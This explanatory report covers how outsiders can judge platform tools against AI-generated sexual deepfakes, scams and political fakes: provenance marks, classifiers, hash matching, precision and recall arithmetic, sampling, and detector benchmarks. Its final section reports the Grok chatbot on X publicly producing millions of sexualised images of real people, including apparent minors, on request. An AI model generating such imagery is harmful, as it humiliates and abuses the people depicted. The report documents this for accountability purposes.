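# How outsiders can judge whether platform tools against AI-generated abuse work

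## What are the tools, and what would it mean for them to work?

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that software has generated or substantially altered, now mostly with generative AI. Most are harmless, but some are abusive, and the companies behind social networks, video sites and search engines run tools to find the abusive material and label or remove it. The companies can check these tools at least partly against their own logs. Outsiders depend on what the companies publish, tests run from the outside, and data the law requires platforms to hand over.

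### The abuse

A deepfake is synthetic media that resembles real or plausible people, places or events and could pass as authentic. A sexual deepfake puts an identifiable person into nude or sexual imagery without their consent. It is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes real photographs shared against the will of the person shown. Making a sexual deepfake now takes very little effort because "nudify" services can generate a nude image from an ordinary photo. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such sites draw over 40 million unique visitors a month. It also cites a study of the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the people targeted were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

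Synthetic child sexual abuse material is a separate legal category. Consent is irrelevant, and under some definitions the image need not show a real child. A moderator can often decide from the image alone. With an adult, the moderator needs to know whether the person is real and whether they consented, and consent can't be determined from the image.

Impersonation scams use the face or voice of someone the victim trusts, such as a celebrity who appears to endorse an investment or a relative who appears to need money. Deceptive political media show a candidate or official saying or doing something they never said or did. Both do harm by deceiving viewers, so a viewer who knows the clip is fake mostly avoids the harm. But a sexual deepfake humiliates the person shown even if every viewer knows it is fake.

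### How the tools operate

A classifier is a model that has learned from examples sorted by people. It gives each new upload a score, and the platform picks a threshold above which it will label the post, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Some classifiers estimate how likely it is that a post was made with AI, others how likely it is that the post breaks a rule, such as the ban on fraud. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more legitimate posts, so a classifier's performance needs to be measured by both precision (the share of flagged items that broke the rule) and recall (the share of all rule-breaking items that it flagged). Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, say detectors of AI origin are generally less reliable than marks added when the content is created. They work at Google DeepMind and are describing their own marking system, so they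 have an interest, but Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, also warn of low accuracy and bias.

Provenance marks avoid the guessing because the generator adds a machine-readable sign of AI origin when it makes the file. One version is signed metadata under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The software attaches a record, called a manifest, that lists what happened to the file ("created", "edited"), and signs it cryptographically. The manifest also holds a fingerprint of the file, so any later change to the file invalidates the record. A reader then checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. According to C2PA (2025), a valid credential means that a known signer vouches for the record and nobody has tampered with it, but it doesn't establish that the content is true.

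Metadata is stored alongside the picture and is easily lost. Taking a screenshot, resizing the picture or changing the file format can remove it, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). When the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis tested this for *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (2025), saving an AI-generated video to a laptop and uploading it to a different platform stripped the metadata that many services rely on.

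SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, uses two neural networks. The encoder changes pixels across the finished image too slightly for people to see, and the decoder later looks for those changes. Gowal and colleagues set the false alarm rate at one unmarked image in a thousand, then measure how many marked images the decoder misses after changes such as cropping and compression. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Because the encoder works on finished images, other companies' generators can use it too. OpenAI added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July.

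Platforms that read either kind of mark can attach an AI label, which tells users that a post is AI-generated or altered. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that platforms were inconsistent in labeling more than 200 test posts. A missing mark doesn't prove that a post isn't AI-generated, because somebody may have removed the mark or the generator may never have added one, which is common with open-source models.

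Hash matching works only on material that somebody has already identified, so it cannot catch a newly generated deepfake. The platform computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload and compares it with a list. Perceptual hashing gives similar pictures similar fingerprints, so a match can survive resizing, cropping or a colour change. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on child abuse investigations, describes Microsoft's PhotoDNA and similar tools as highly effective at finding known images but unable to find new ones.

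The lists also differ by type of abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, added 317,101 images and videos of child abuse to its list in 2025. There is no comparable list for adults because, as *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) explains, an image doesn't record whether the person shown consented. StopNCII.org gets round this by having the person shown start the process. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, that person's device computes the hash, and the image never leaves it. Participating companies then search for matches and remove those that break their own policies. Sharing lists between companies is hard because their systems use different hash formats. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes partners re-hashing more than 220,000 known videos into formats that Google's and Meta's systems could read.

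Report-and-remove channels rely on people to find abusive content and report it through a form, after which the platform decides what to do. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett examined the forms and policies of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. They found that most of these services leave a reported intimate image visible while they review it. In some cases, the platform hides the image only from the person who reported it. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) within 48 hours of a valid request.

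Likeness detection, the newest of these tools, searches for a particular person's face. On YouTube, an adult enrols with a government ID and a short selfie video, and the system compares their face with those in new uploads. The person reviews the likely matches and can ask YouTube to remove them. YouTube's help page describes a single scan of each new video, so the tool seems to miss videos uploaded before the person enrolled. According to the same page, the matches may include genuine footage, and the tool misses some fakes. YouTube may also decline to remove a match because it protects parody and satire, as it explained in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*.

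These tools are changing quickly. YouTube added voice matching in September 2026 (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*), and by November the system could block matches (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). TikTok launched its own tool for public figures worldwide on 20 November, with a wave of European elections due the next year (CP24, 2026, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*). People with no channel and no public role, who now make up many of the targets of nudify services, get little from these tools.

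### What platforms say about their own detection

Gao and colleagues tried to find out which tools platforms use by reading what the platforms publish. Between April and June 2025 they scraped 2,518 pages from 40 popular services and kept the passages about AI-generated content. Twenty-seven of the services state how they govern such content. Of these, 25 extend existing rules, such as the ban on impersonation, to AI-generated content, and 18 have provisions on disclosure or labels.

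The documents contain much less about detection. Only five platforms, owned by three companies, give details of how they find AI content that breaks their rules: Facebook, Instagram and Threads (all owned by Meta), Reddit, and YouTube. Even these details can be thin. One example is Meta's remark that it has a network of nearly 100 independent fact-checkers. The platforms are a little more open about how they identify AI content for labelling. Nine mention reading provenance marks, and five mention classifiers. Two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal if their human-made work is labelled as AI by mistake.

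These are counts of statements, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. A platform can run a good classifier and never mention it, or announce one that barely works. The snapshot also predates much of the growth of likeness detection. Still, tests are harder to design when platforms don't say what kind of tool they use, because a tool that reads metadata and a tool that scores pixels fail on different material.

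### One image, from creation to harm

Suppose a man copies a clothed photograph from a former classmate's profile and uses a nudify service to turn it into a convincing nude. Platform figures don't cover this step because the nude hasn't reached a platform. Outsiders can measure how often such services comply by testing them. Mai and colleagues cite a test of 155 face-swap services in which 70% complied with requests for nude images.

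He posts the picture. Hash matching finds nothing because the picture is new. It probably has no provenance mark, since a nudify service has little reason to add one. If the site permits adult content, nudity alone doesn't break its rules. The image goes up and becomes a false negative, an abusive item that the platform's tools missed. The platform's log shows an ordinary post. Judging the tools at this step would require the share of abusive uploads that get through, which can't be calculated from the number of removals alone.

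Then people see it, and how many do depends on who shares it and what the recommendation system does. Of two images that each stay up for a day, one may get ten viewers and the other a hundred thousand, so hours online and views before removal are separate measures.

On Friday morning a friend tells her about the image. She reports it at once, and the platform removes it on Sunday morning. Removal took 48 hours from her report, which meets the American deadline, but the image was online for six days. Both figures are correct, but a platform looks better if it publishes only the first, which leaves out the four days before her report.

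The decision to remove the picture also needs checking. If the picture had been the consensual work of an adult performer and the report malicious, removing it would have been a false positive, meaning that the platform acted on a legitimate item. A total of removals includes both correct and incorrect decisions.

A week later, somebody who saved the image uploads it again, slightly cropped. If the platform kept a hash, it may block the copy before anyone sees it, and the share of re-uploads it blocks would be a useful measure. If the copy goes to a site that shares no hashes, it won't appear in the first platform's figures, and she is no better off. Researchers use the term displacement for abuse that moves to another site, service or format after one platform acts.

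The last and most important step is the effect on the person targeted. Harlan and colleagues describe persistent psychological and social harm that reaches into people's personal and working lives. Server logs don't record that harm, so someone has to ask the people affected. Speed of removal is only a loose guide to it, because an employer may see the picture before it is taken down.

Most published figures measure activity in the middle of this chain. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports two million images and over 785,000 cases. These figures are good evidence that people use the service, but they don't measure how many copies the partner companies then blocked or missed. Low counts are also hard to interpret. YouTube has called the number of removals through likeness detection "very small" so far, according to eWeek's *YouTube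 Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. There may be few fakes of enrolled people, the scan may miss them, people may look at their matches and leave them up, or YouTube may turn requests down.

Labels should be judged separately from removal. A label tells viewers where a post came from, while removal stops them seeing it. A realistic but harmless video of a street scene needs only a correct label. For the picture of the classmate, a label would be nearly worthless, because the harm to her doesn't come from viewers' confusion about its origin. A real intimate photograph shared without consent should be removed, but it should not carry an AI label. Gao and colleagues quote YouTube's acknowledgement that "labeling alone may not be enough to mitigate the risk of harm". A platform could label every AI-generated post correctly and still fail to deal with NCII, or it could deal with NCII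 well and label poorly.

### Who is looking in

An outsider here is anyone judging the tools who doesn't work for the platform, including academics, journalists, regulators, auditors, and the people whom the abuse targets. They have access to very different evidence. The woman in the example knows one case from start to finish but doesn't know how typical it is. A journalist or an academic can post harmless test material and record what happens, but learns little that way about the abuse already in circulation. Auditors and regulators can see more of the platform's internal workings, if the law lets them.

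The main such law in the EU is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets transparency, risk and data-access duties for online platforms. The strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly EU users. Among other things, these platforms must publish reports on their moderation, undergo independent audits and give researchers vetted by a national regulator access to some non-public data.

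Voluntary access tends to be narrower. Google opened its SynthID checker to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The checker covers marks from four companies, but Google bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A reporter can therefore check one suspicious video, but an academic cannot use the tool to measure what share of a hundred thousand posts carry a mark.

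## Why can a tool be 95% accurate and still miss most abuse?

A tool's accuracy is the share of its decisions that are correct. Nearly all posts on a platform are legitimate, so a tool can be correct nearly every time by leaving posts up, and the abuse it misses barely lowers its accuracy.

### Four outcomes and four measures

For any post there are four possible outcomes, which statisticians set out in a table called a confusion matrix.

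| | The post is abusive | The post is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool acts on it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| The tool leaves it alone | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on false positives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are actually abusive, while the false positive rate is the share of legitimate posts that the tool flags. A tool can have a false positive rate of 1% and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

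Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are abusive. Its tool catches 90% of the abuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 9,000 abusive posts and misses 1,000. It also flags 99,900 legitimate posts and leaves the other 9,890,100 alone. Its recall is 90% and its accuracy is about 99%. Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flagged posts are abusive, so its precision is about 8%. If the platform automatically removed every flagged post, it would take down about eleven legitimate posts for each abusive one. A tool that never flagged anything would miss all the abuse, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 99.9%.

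### Prevalence drives precision

The next table keeps the same tool and the same 10 million posts and changes only the share of posts that are abusive.

| Prevalence | Abusive posts caught | Legitimate posts flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500,000 | 50,000 | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 900,000 | 90,000 | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% | 99.0% |
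| 0.01% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 99.0% |

Accuracy goes up as precision collapses. With π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, the general formula, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also gives, is:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A simpler formula is the ratio of correct flags to wrong ones, which is π/(1 − π) × R/F. In the example, that is 1/999 × 90, or about 0.09 correct flags for every wrong one.

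The formula also shows that when abuse is rare, cutting false positives raises precision much more than improving recall does. At 0.1% prevalence, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead lifts precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. If abuse is ten times rarer, the false positive rate must be about ten times lower to keep precision the same.

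The share of images that are synthetic can change which tool is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single image detector with an ensemble, which combines several detectors. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of the images the single detector flags are synthetic, compared with only 13% for the ensemble, because the ensemble wrongly flags real images 9.4 times as often. The ensemble did better in the paper's main results, which don't account for how rare synthetic images are.

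### Moving the threshold

Suppose the platform in the example raises its classifier's threshold, and this cuts the false positive rate to 0.05% and recall to 70%. The tool now flags 4,995 legitimate posts instead of 99,900, and precision rises to 58%. But it misses 3,000 abusive posts instead of 1,000. Suppose instead the platform lowers the threshold until recall reaches 97% and the false positive rate reaches 5%. The tool misses only 300 abusive posts but flags nearly half a million legitimate ones.

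The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. A platform with enough human reviewers can tolerate low precision if a flag only sends a post to one of them, but if a flag deletes the post, low precision means many wrongful removals. A platform can also raise either precision or recall just by moving the threshold, without improving the tool, and outsiders may not be able to tell if it reports only one of the two.

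Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing how well detectors rank items, but it doesn't change with how common fakes are, and it covers thresholds that no platform would tolerate. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 difficult images and found several that ranked images well but classified them poorly at their default threshold. Recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate would be more informative for a platform.

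### A filter that is right 95% of the time

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter that shows how misleading accuracy can be. They used 1.7 million reader comments from news sites, each rated by at least ten people, and counted a comment as toxic if half of its raters called it toxic. About 100,000 comments, or 5.9%, met that standard. They then trained a simple model to find the ten words that best predicted toxicity, and built the filter around those words.

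The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which roughly 33,000 were toxic. Its precision was 58% and its recall was 33%, so two thirds of the toxic comments stayed up. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but on the same figures, having no filter would have scored about 94%.

This example used text comments and a toy filter, but the arithmetic is the same for deepfakes. It also matters legally, because the DSA requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated tools without defining accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that the phrase should mean precision and recall, because each false positive restricts somebody's freedom of expression and each false negative leaves up content the law was meant to address.

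### Why recall costs so much more than precision

Precision takes little work to estimate because the tool has already gathered the posts that need checking. People judge a random sample of the flagged posts. In the example with 10 million posts, judging 400 flagged posts would be enough to put precision at 8%, give or take 3 percentage points. Some posts can still be hard to judge. Wei and colleagues point out that many wrongly flagged posts are borderline, and deciding whether one is illegal may take a lawyer or even a court.

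Recall also depends on the false negatives, which are scattered among the posts the tool did not flag. In the example, there are 1,000 of them among 9.9 million posts. A reviewer who checked 10,000 of those posts at random would expect to find one, but could easily find none or two. The estimate of missed abuse would then be zero or about double the true figure.

The sample size follows from the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth. If a share p of the unflagged posts is abusive and reviewers check n of them at random, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the estimate will be within 1.96 standard errors of p. To keep that margin within some fraction r of p, set 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to r × p and solve for n:

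n = (1.96/r)² × (1 − p)/p

For a margin of 20%, the first term is about 96. When p is small, n is therefore roughly 96/p, so reviewers have to label enough posts to find about 96 abusive ones, however rare those are. Wei and colleagues' table gives 865 labels when 10% of posts are abusive, 9,508 at 1% and 95,941 at 0.1%. Halving the margin to 10% would quadruple the number of labels needed.

In the example, where about 0.01% of the unflagged posts are abusive, the formula gives about 950,000 labels. Wei and colleagues' annotator labeled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that pace, the labeling would take almost 1,600 hours, and video would presumably take much longer.

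Recall is somewhat easier to estimate when the tool is good. If the platform knows its tool caught 9,000 abusive posts and missed between 500 and 1,500, recall is between 86% and 95%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Estimating the number of missed posts to within 50%, as in this example, takes about 150,000 labels. When recall is low, uncertainty about the missed posts affects the recall estimate more. For the keyword filter, even a 20% margin on the number of missed comments leaves recall between 29% and 38%.

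Reviewers also make mistakes, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. If they wrongly called one legitimate post in a thousand abusive, then in the example they would report about ten legitimate posts as misses for every real miss. When two people labelled the same 100 Reddit comments for Wei and colleagues, they agreed on 96. That is good agreement for a task like this, but far too low for measuring abuse this rare, so somebody would have to recheck every apparent miss. For sexual deepfakes even a second check may not be enough, since reviewers can't see from the image whether the person consented.

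### Stratified sampling

Random sampling wastes most of its labels on posts that are obviously fine. Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which concentrates the labels where the answer is in doubt. It works as follows:

1. Train a second classifier and use it to score every post that the moderation tool left alone.
2. Sort the posts by score and cut them into equal-sized bins. Wei and colleagues used eight.
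3. Have people label a small pilot sample from each bin, here 50 posts, to get a rough idea of how much abuse the bin contains.
4. Share out the remaining labels in proportion to each bin's size multiplied by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the share of abuse in that bin. A bin that is almost all legitimate or almost all abusive gets few labels, and a mixed bin gets many.
5. Work out the share of abuse in each bin from the human labels and average these shares, weighting each bin by its size. Multiplying the result by the number of unflagged posts gives the false negatives, and recall follows.

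An idealised case shows where the saving comes from. Suppose 90% of posts are in a bin where 0.1% are abusive, and the other 10% are in a bin where 40% are abusive. Overall prevalence is then about 4.1%, and estimating it from a random sample with a 20% relative margin of error would take around 2,250 labels. Taking 63% of the labelled posts from the smaller bin cuts the total to about 340.

The second classifier only selects which content people review, and the reviewers judge whether it is abuse. A bad classifier therefore makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result.

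In the keyword experiment, 4.1% of the comments that the filter left up were toxic. Estimating that share within 20% took 2,247 labels with random sampling and about 940 with stratified sampling, or 58% fewer. Stratified sampling would have taken 353 labels with perfect bins and a perfect allocation, but that would require knowing the answers in advance.

Stratified sampling saved less labeling on real forums. Wei and colleagues used a classifier trained on one Reddit community to estimate recall, the share of personal attacks that moderators removed, in six others. Stratified sampling cut the labels needed by between 15% and 42%. Recall was at most about 10% in the politics forum and at most about 84% in the legal advice forum. These are upper limits because Wei and colleagues couldn't see the text of removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack.

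So outsiders can estimate recall, or at least set an upper limit on it, when the posts are public and the abuse is fairly common. Rare abuse still requires many labels. In the example with 10 million posts, reducing the number of labels by 58% would leave about 400,000 to collect, and only the platform has the full set of unflagged posts to sample from.

### Laboratory scores and real posts

Developers usually test their detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of files with known answers. The detectors in this literature are built to identify whether a file is AI-generated or manipulated, so a correct flag doesn't establish that a post is abusive. Benchmarks also tend to contain a much higher proportion of fakes than a platform does, which makes precision, the share of flags that are correct, higher in the test than it would be on the platform. Detectors also catch a smaller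 share of fakes when the files come from real posts.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly AI-made in 2024. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. The open-source detectors they tested had done very well on the benchmarks in the papers that introduced them. On the new material, their AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video detector GenConViT fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and the audio detector AASIST fell from 1.00 to 0.43, below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. None of the 22 commercial models they tested reached 90% accuracy.

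More recent detectors still do worse on images found online than on earlier benchmarks. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing scores 50%. All ten specialised image detectors scored below their own average on eight earlier benchmarks, by 5 to 36 percentage points. The one with the best earlier average, a baseline that Yu and colleagues had trained themselves, dropped from 95.0% to 60.6%. It wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the genuine photographs, but it caught just 23% of the fakes.

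General-purpose AI models did better. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such models may have been exposed to the images before, which may have helped Gemini. Some models also relied on what surrounded the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped captions, watermarks and other such material from 126 images, the share of fakes that GPT-5.6-sol caught fell from 62% to 34%.

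Newer generators explain part of the drop. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on about 21,700 images from X posts to which users had proposed corrective notes. Half were AI-generated and half were real pictures with misleading captions. The detector RINE caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. False positive rates hardly changed. The researchers labelled the images using keywords and a language model, and the labels matched a manual check on 91% of the AI images. Some of the apparent detection errors are therefore labelling errors, but probably too few to explain RINE's 35-point fall.

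Detectors also tend to miss small edits. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of their edited images, and in 17 of those pairs most detectors classified both versions as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to fake proof that somebody had cleared a fire hazard, and none of the 24 detectors distinguished the edited version from the original.

It is less clear how much compression and resizing matter. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector developer's own paper, cites a benchmark in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, added compression, blur and similar changes to political deepfakes from social media and saw little effect on most detectors. They suggest the files had already been processed so much that a little more made no difference.

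Lin and colleagues' study shows that accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. Most of their 232 images and 173 videos were fake, so a dummy detector that called everything fake scored very well. Only four of nine commercial image tools were more accurate than the dummy, and none of the three video tools were. One image tool, Incode, was 91% accurate but had an AUC of 53%, so it could barely tell fakes from real images. The video tool Hive Moderation had a respectable AUC of 78% but was only 45% accurate, because its threshold let about two thirds of the fakes through. Several vendors in the study advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%, and four of the tools tested scored below 65%.

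Better tuning can recover some of the lost performance. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retuned one of the simple open-source methods that had done badly on Chandra and colleagues' images. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, about level with the 82% of the leading commercial detector. Large platforms have far more recent material to train on than any academic, so their detectors may well beat the public ones, but outsiders can't tell without published recall figures.

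Results on real posts also need adjusting for how common fakes are. One of the best commercial image models in Chandra and colleagues' test had a precision of 99% and a recall of 71%, in a set where 61% of the images were fake. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%. On a platform where 0.1% of images are fake, the same model's precision would be about 6%. It might do better in practice, because the genuine images in the test were ones somebody had found suspicious, and ordinary holiday photographs should cause fewer false alarms.

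The same selection could make recall on these collections higher or lower than recall on a platform. The collections contain fakes that a user or fact-checker noticed, so they leave out fakes that fooled everyone and many that were too obvious to report. They also lean heavily towards news and politics, so they are weak evidence of how well a tool detects sexual deepfakes.

### What a vendor's claim would need to state

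The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already challenged one accuracy claim. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate and made the claim for "all types of text" (Federal Register, 2025). According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence when it makes claims about how well its detectors work, and to keep that evidence.

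Keeping the evidence lets the regulator check a claim later, but a buyer or a journalist needs the details alongside the claim. The vendor should say whether its tool detects AI origin or abuse, and how it determined the correct label for each test file. It should also say how many test files it used, where and when it collected them, and whether any were also used to train the tool. It should report recall and the false positive rate separately for images, video and audio, with margins of error, and state which version of the tool and what threshold it tested. It should also report how many files the tool rejected without classifying, because leaving them out can make a score look better. Incode, for example, rejects images in which it finds no face.

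Calculating precision requires an assumption about prevalence. Because prevalence is seldom known exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends stating the assumed figure and showing precision across a range of plausible prevalence rates.

A test needs many genuine files to show that a tool's false positive rate is low. If a tool flags none of n genuine files, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 genuine files with no false alarms. Deshmukh and colleagues' test had 21 genuine images, so a tool that got all of them right could still have a false positive rate as high as 13%.

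A usable claim might be that version 4 of a detector, at a threshold of 0.8, caught 62% (±2 points) of 2,000 AI-made images and wrongly flagged 0.3% (±0.1 points) of 18,000 genuine ones. It would also include that all the images came from public posts between June and August 2026, that none had been used to train the detector, and that the tool did not accept 4% of the files. A reader could then work out that about 68% of its flags would be correct on a platform where 1% of images are AI-made, and about 17% where 0.1% are.

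## How common is AI-generated abuse, and who can count it?

Meta removed more than 344,000 ads for nudify apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Whether that is a good result depends on how many such ads there were. If there were 350,000, Meta caught nearly all of them, but if there were 3 million, it missed most. A rise in removals would be just as hard to interpret because, as Wei and colleagues point out, removals can go up when there is more abuse, when the platform looks harder, or when it changes its rules. Judging a tool therefore requires a denominator, and there are several to choose from.

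### The same abuse by different measures

Suppose a small social network has 20,000 members. In one month, they write a million posts and view posts 100 million times. Ten of them post 100 sexual deepfakes, which show 80 other members. Each image gets 1,000 views, and 8,000 members see at least one.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are abusive | 100 of 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
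| Share of views that go to abuse | 100,000 of 100,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Share of accounts that posted abuse | 10 of 20,000 | 0.05% |
| Share of members targeted | 80 of 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Share of members who saw abuse | 8,000 of 20,000 | 40% |

If AI-generated abuse makes up one post in ten thousand on the network but two in five members have seen it, the network could truthfully report the first figure and a newspaper the second.

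The measures also change by different amounts when a tool improves. If the network starts removing each image after ten views, the share of views falls a hundredfold, to 0.001%. The share of posts and the number of people targeted stay the same. Views are a sensible unit for scams and political fakes, which do harm by reaching people. They suit NCII less well, because a picture that only ten people saw barely adds to the total, even if those ten were the woman's colleagues.

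### How platforms measure prevalence

Platforms that publish prevalence mostly base their figures on views. Facebook (2019) described sampling the content people see and checking how much of it breaks the rules. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The estimate includes abuse that Facebook removed too late or wrongly left up after review, and abuse that nobody detected or reported.

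Even so, a prevalence based on views can't be converted into recall. Wei and colleagues note that prevalence can be used to estimate the total number of violations, which is needed to calculate recall, but this works only if prevalence is a share of posts. In the small network, applying the 0.1% share of views to a million posts would suggest 1,000 abusive posts when there were 100. A tool that caught all 100 would appear to have a recall of 10%.

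In 2024, Wei and colleagues knew of only three companies that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. YouTube and Snap call theirs the violative view rate, the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues also define prevalence by views, but they use machine learning to help choose the sample and a large language model instead of people to label it.

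Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the fall to language models it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. But in March it announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so the new method may explain some of the fall. If similar models do both enforcement and measurement, the measuring model may also miss images that the enforcement model misses.

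Changes in labelling can move these figures. On Instagram, the same measure went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the sample. The figure rose by about half without any known change in what people saw. An outside assessment in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) concluded that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated under the specified criteria. Such an assessment can confirm that a company followed its method, but the method may not measure what an outsider wants to know.

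Platforms' published prevalence figures don't show how common synthetic abuse is. Meta's overview breaks prevalence down by policy area, such as nudity or violence, but gives no separate figure for synthetic media. The headline rates of YouTube and Snap combine many kinds of violation. A view of a sexual deepfake on Facebook would presumably count as nudity, together with views of ordinary pornography. Producing a separate figure would be hard even for Meta, because labellers would have to judge both whether the image was synthetic and whether the person had consented. It would also require a very large sample. If one view in a million were of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, estimating that rate to within 20% would require about 96 million labelled views.

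### Counting Grok's images on X

Outsiders rarely know the total number of posts they would need to sample from. The sexualised images that Grok made on X in early 2026 were an exception. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X. In late December 2025, X users began asking that account to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Since every image came from one account, outsiders could count them all and look at a sample.

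In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. Grok posted 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. An AI-assisted search followed by a manual check found 101 sexualised images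 of people who were clearly under 18, which scales up to 23,338.

The random sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the main estimate. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, in either direction. The estimate for images of children is less certain because the sample contained only 101 of them, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The classifier's mistakes add ten times as much uncertainty to the estimate as sampling error does. The centre gives the classifier an F1 score of 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives were more common. If they were equally common, they cancel out and 3 million is about right. If every mistake was a false positive, precision was about 90% and the true total was near 2.7 million. If every mistake was a false negative, the true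 total was about 3.3 million.

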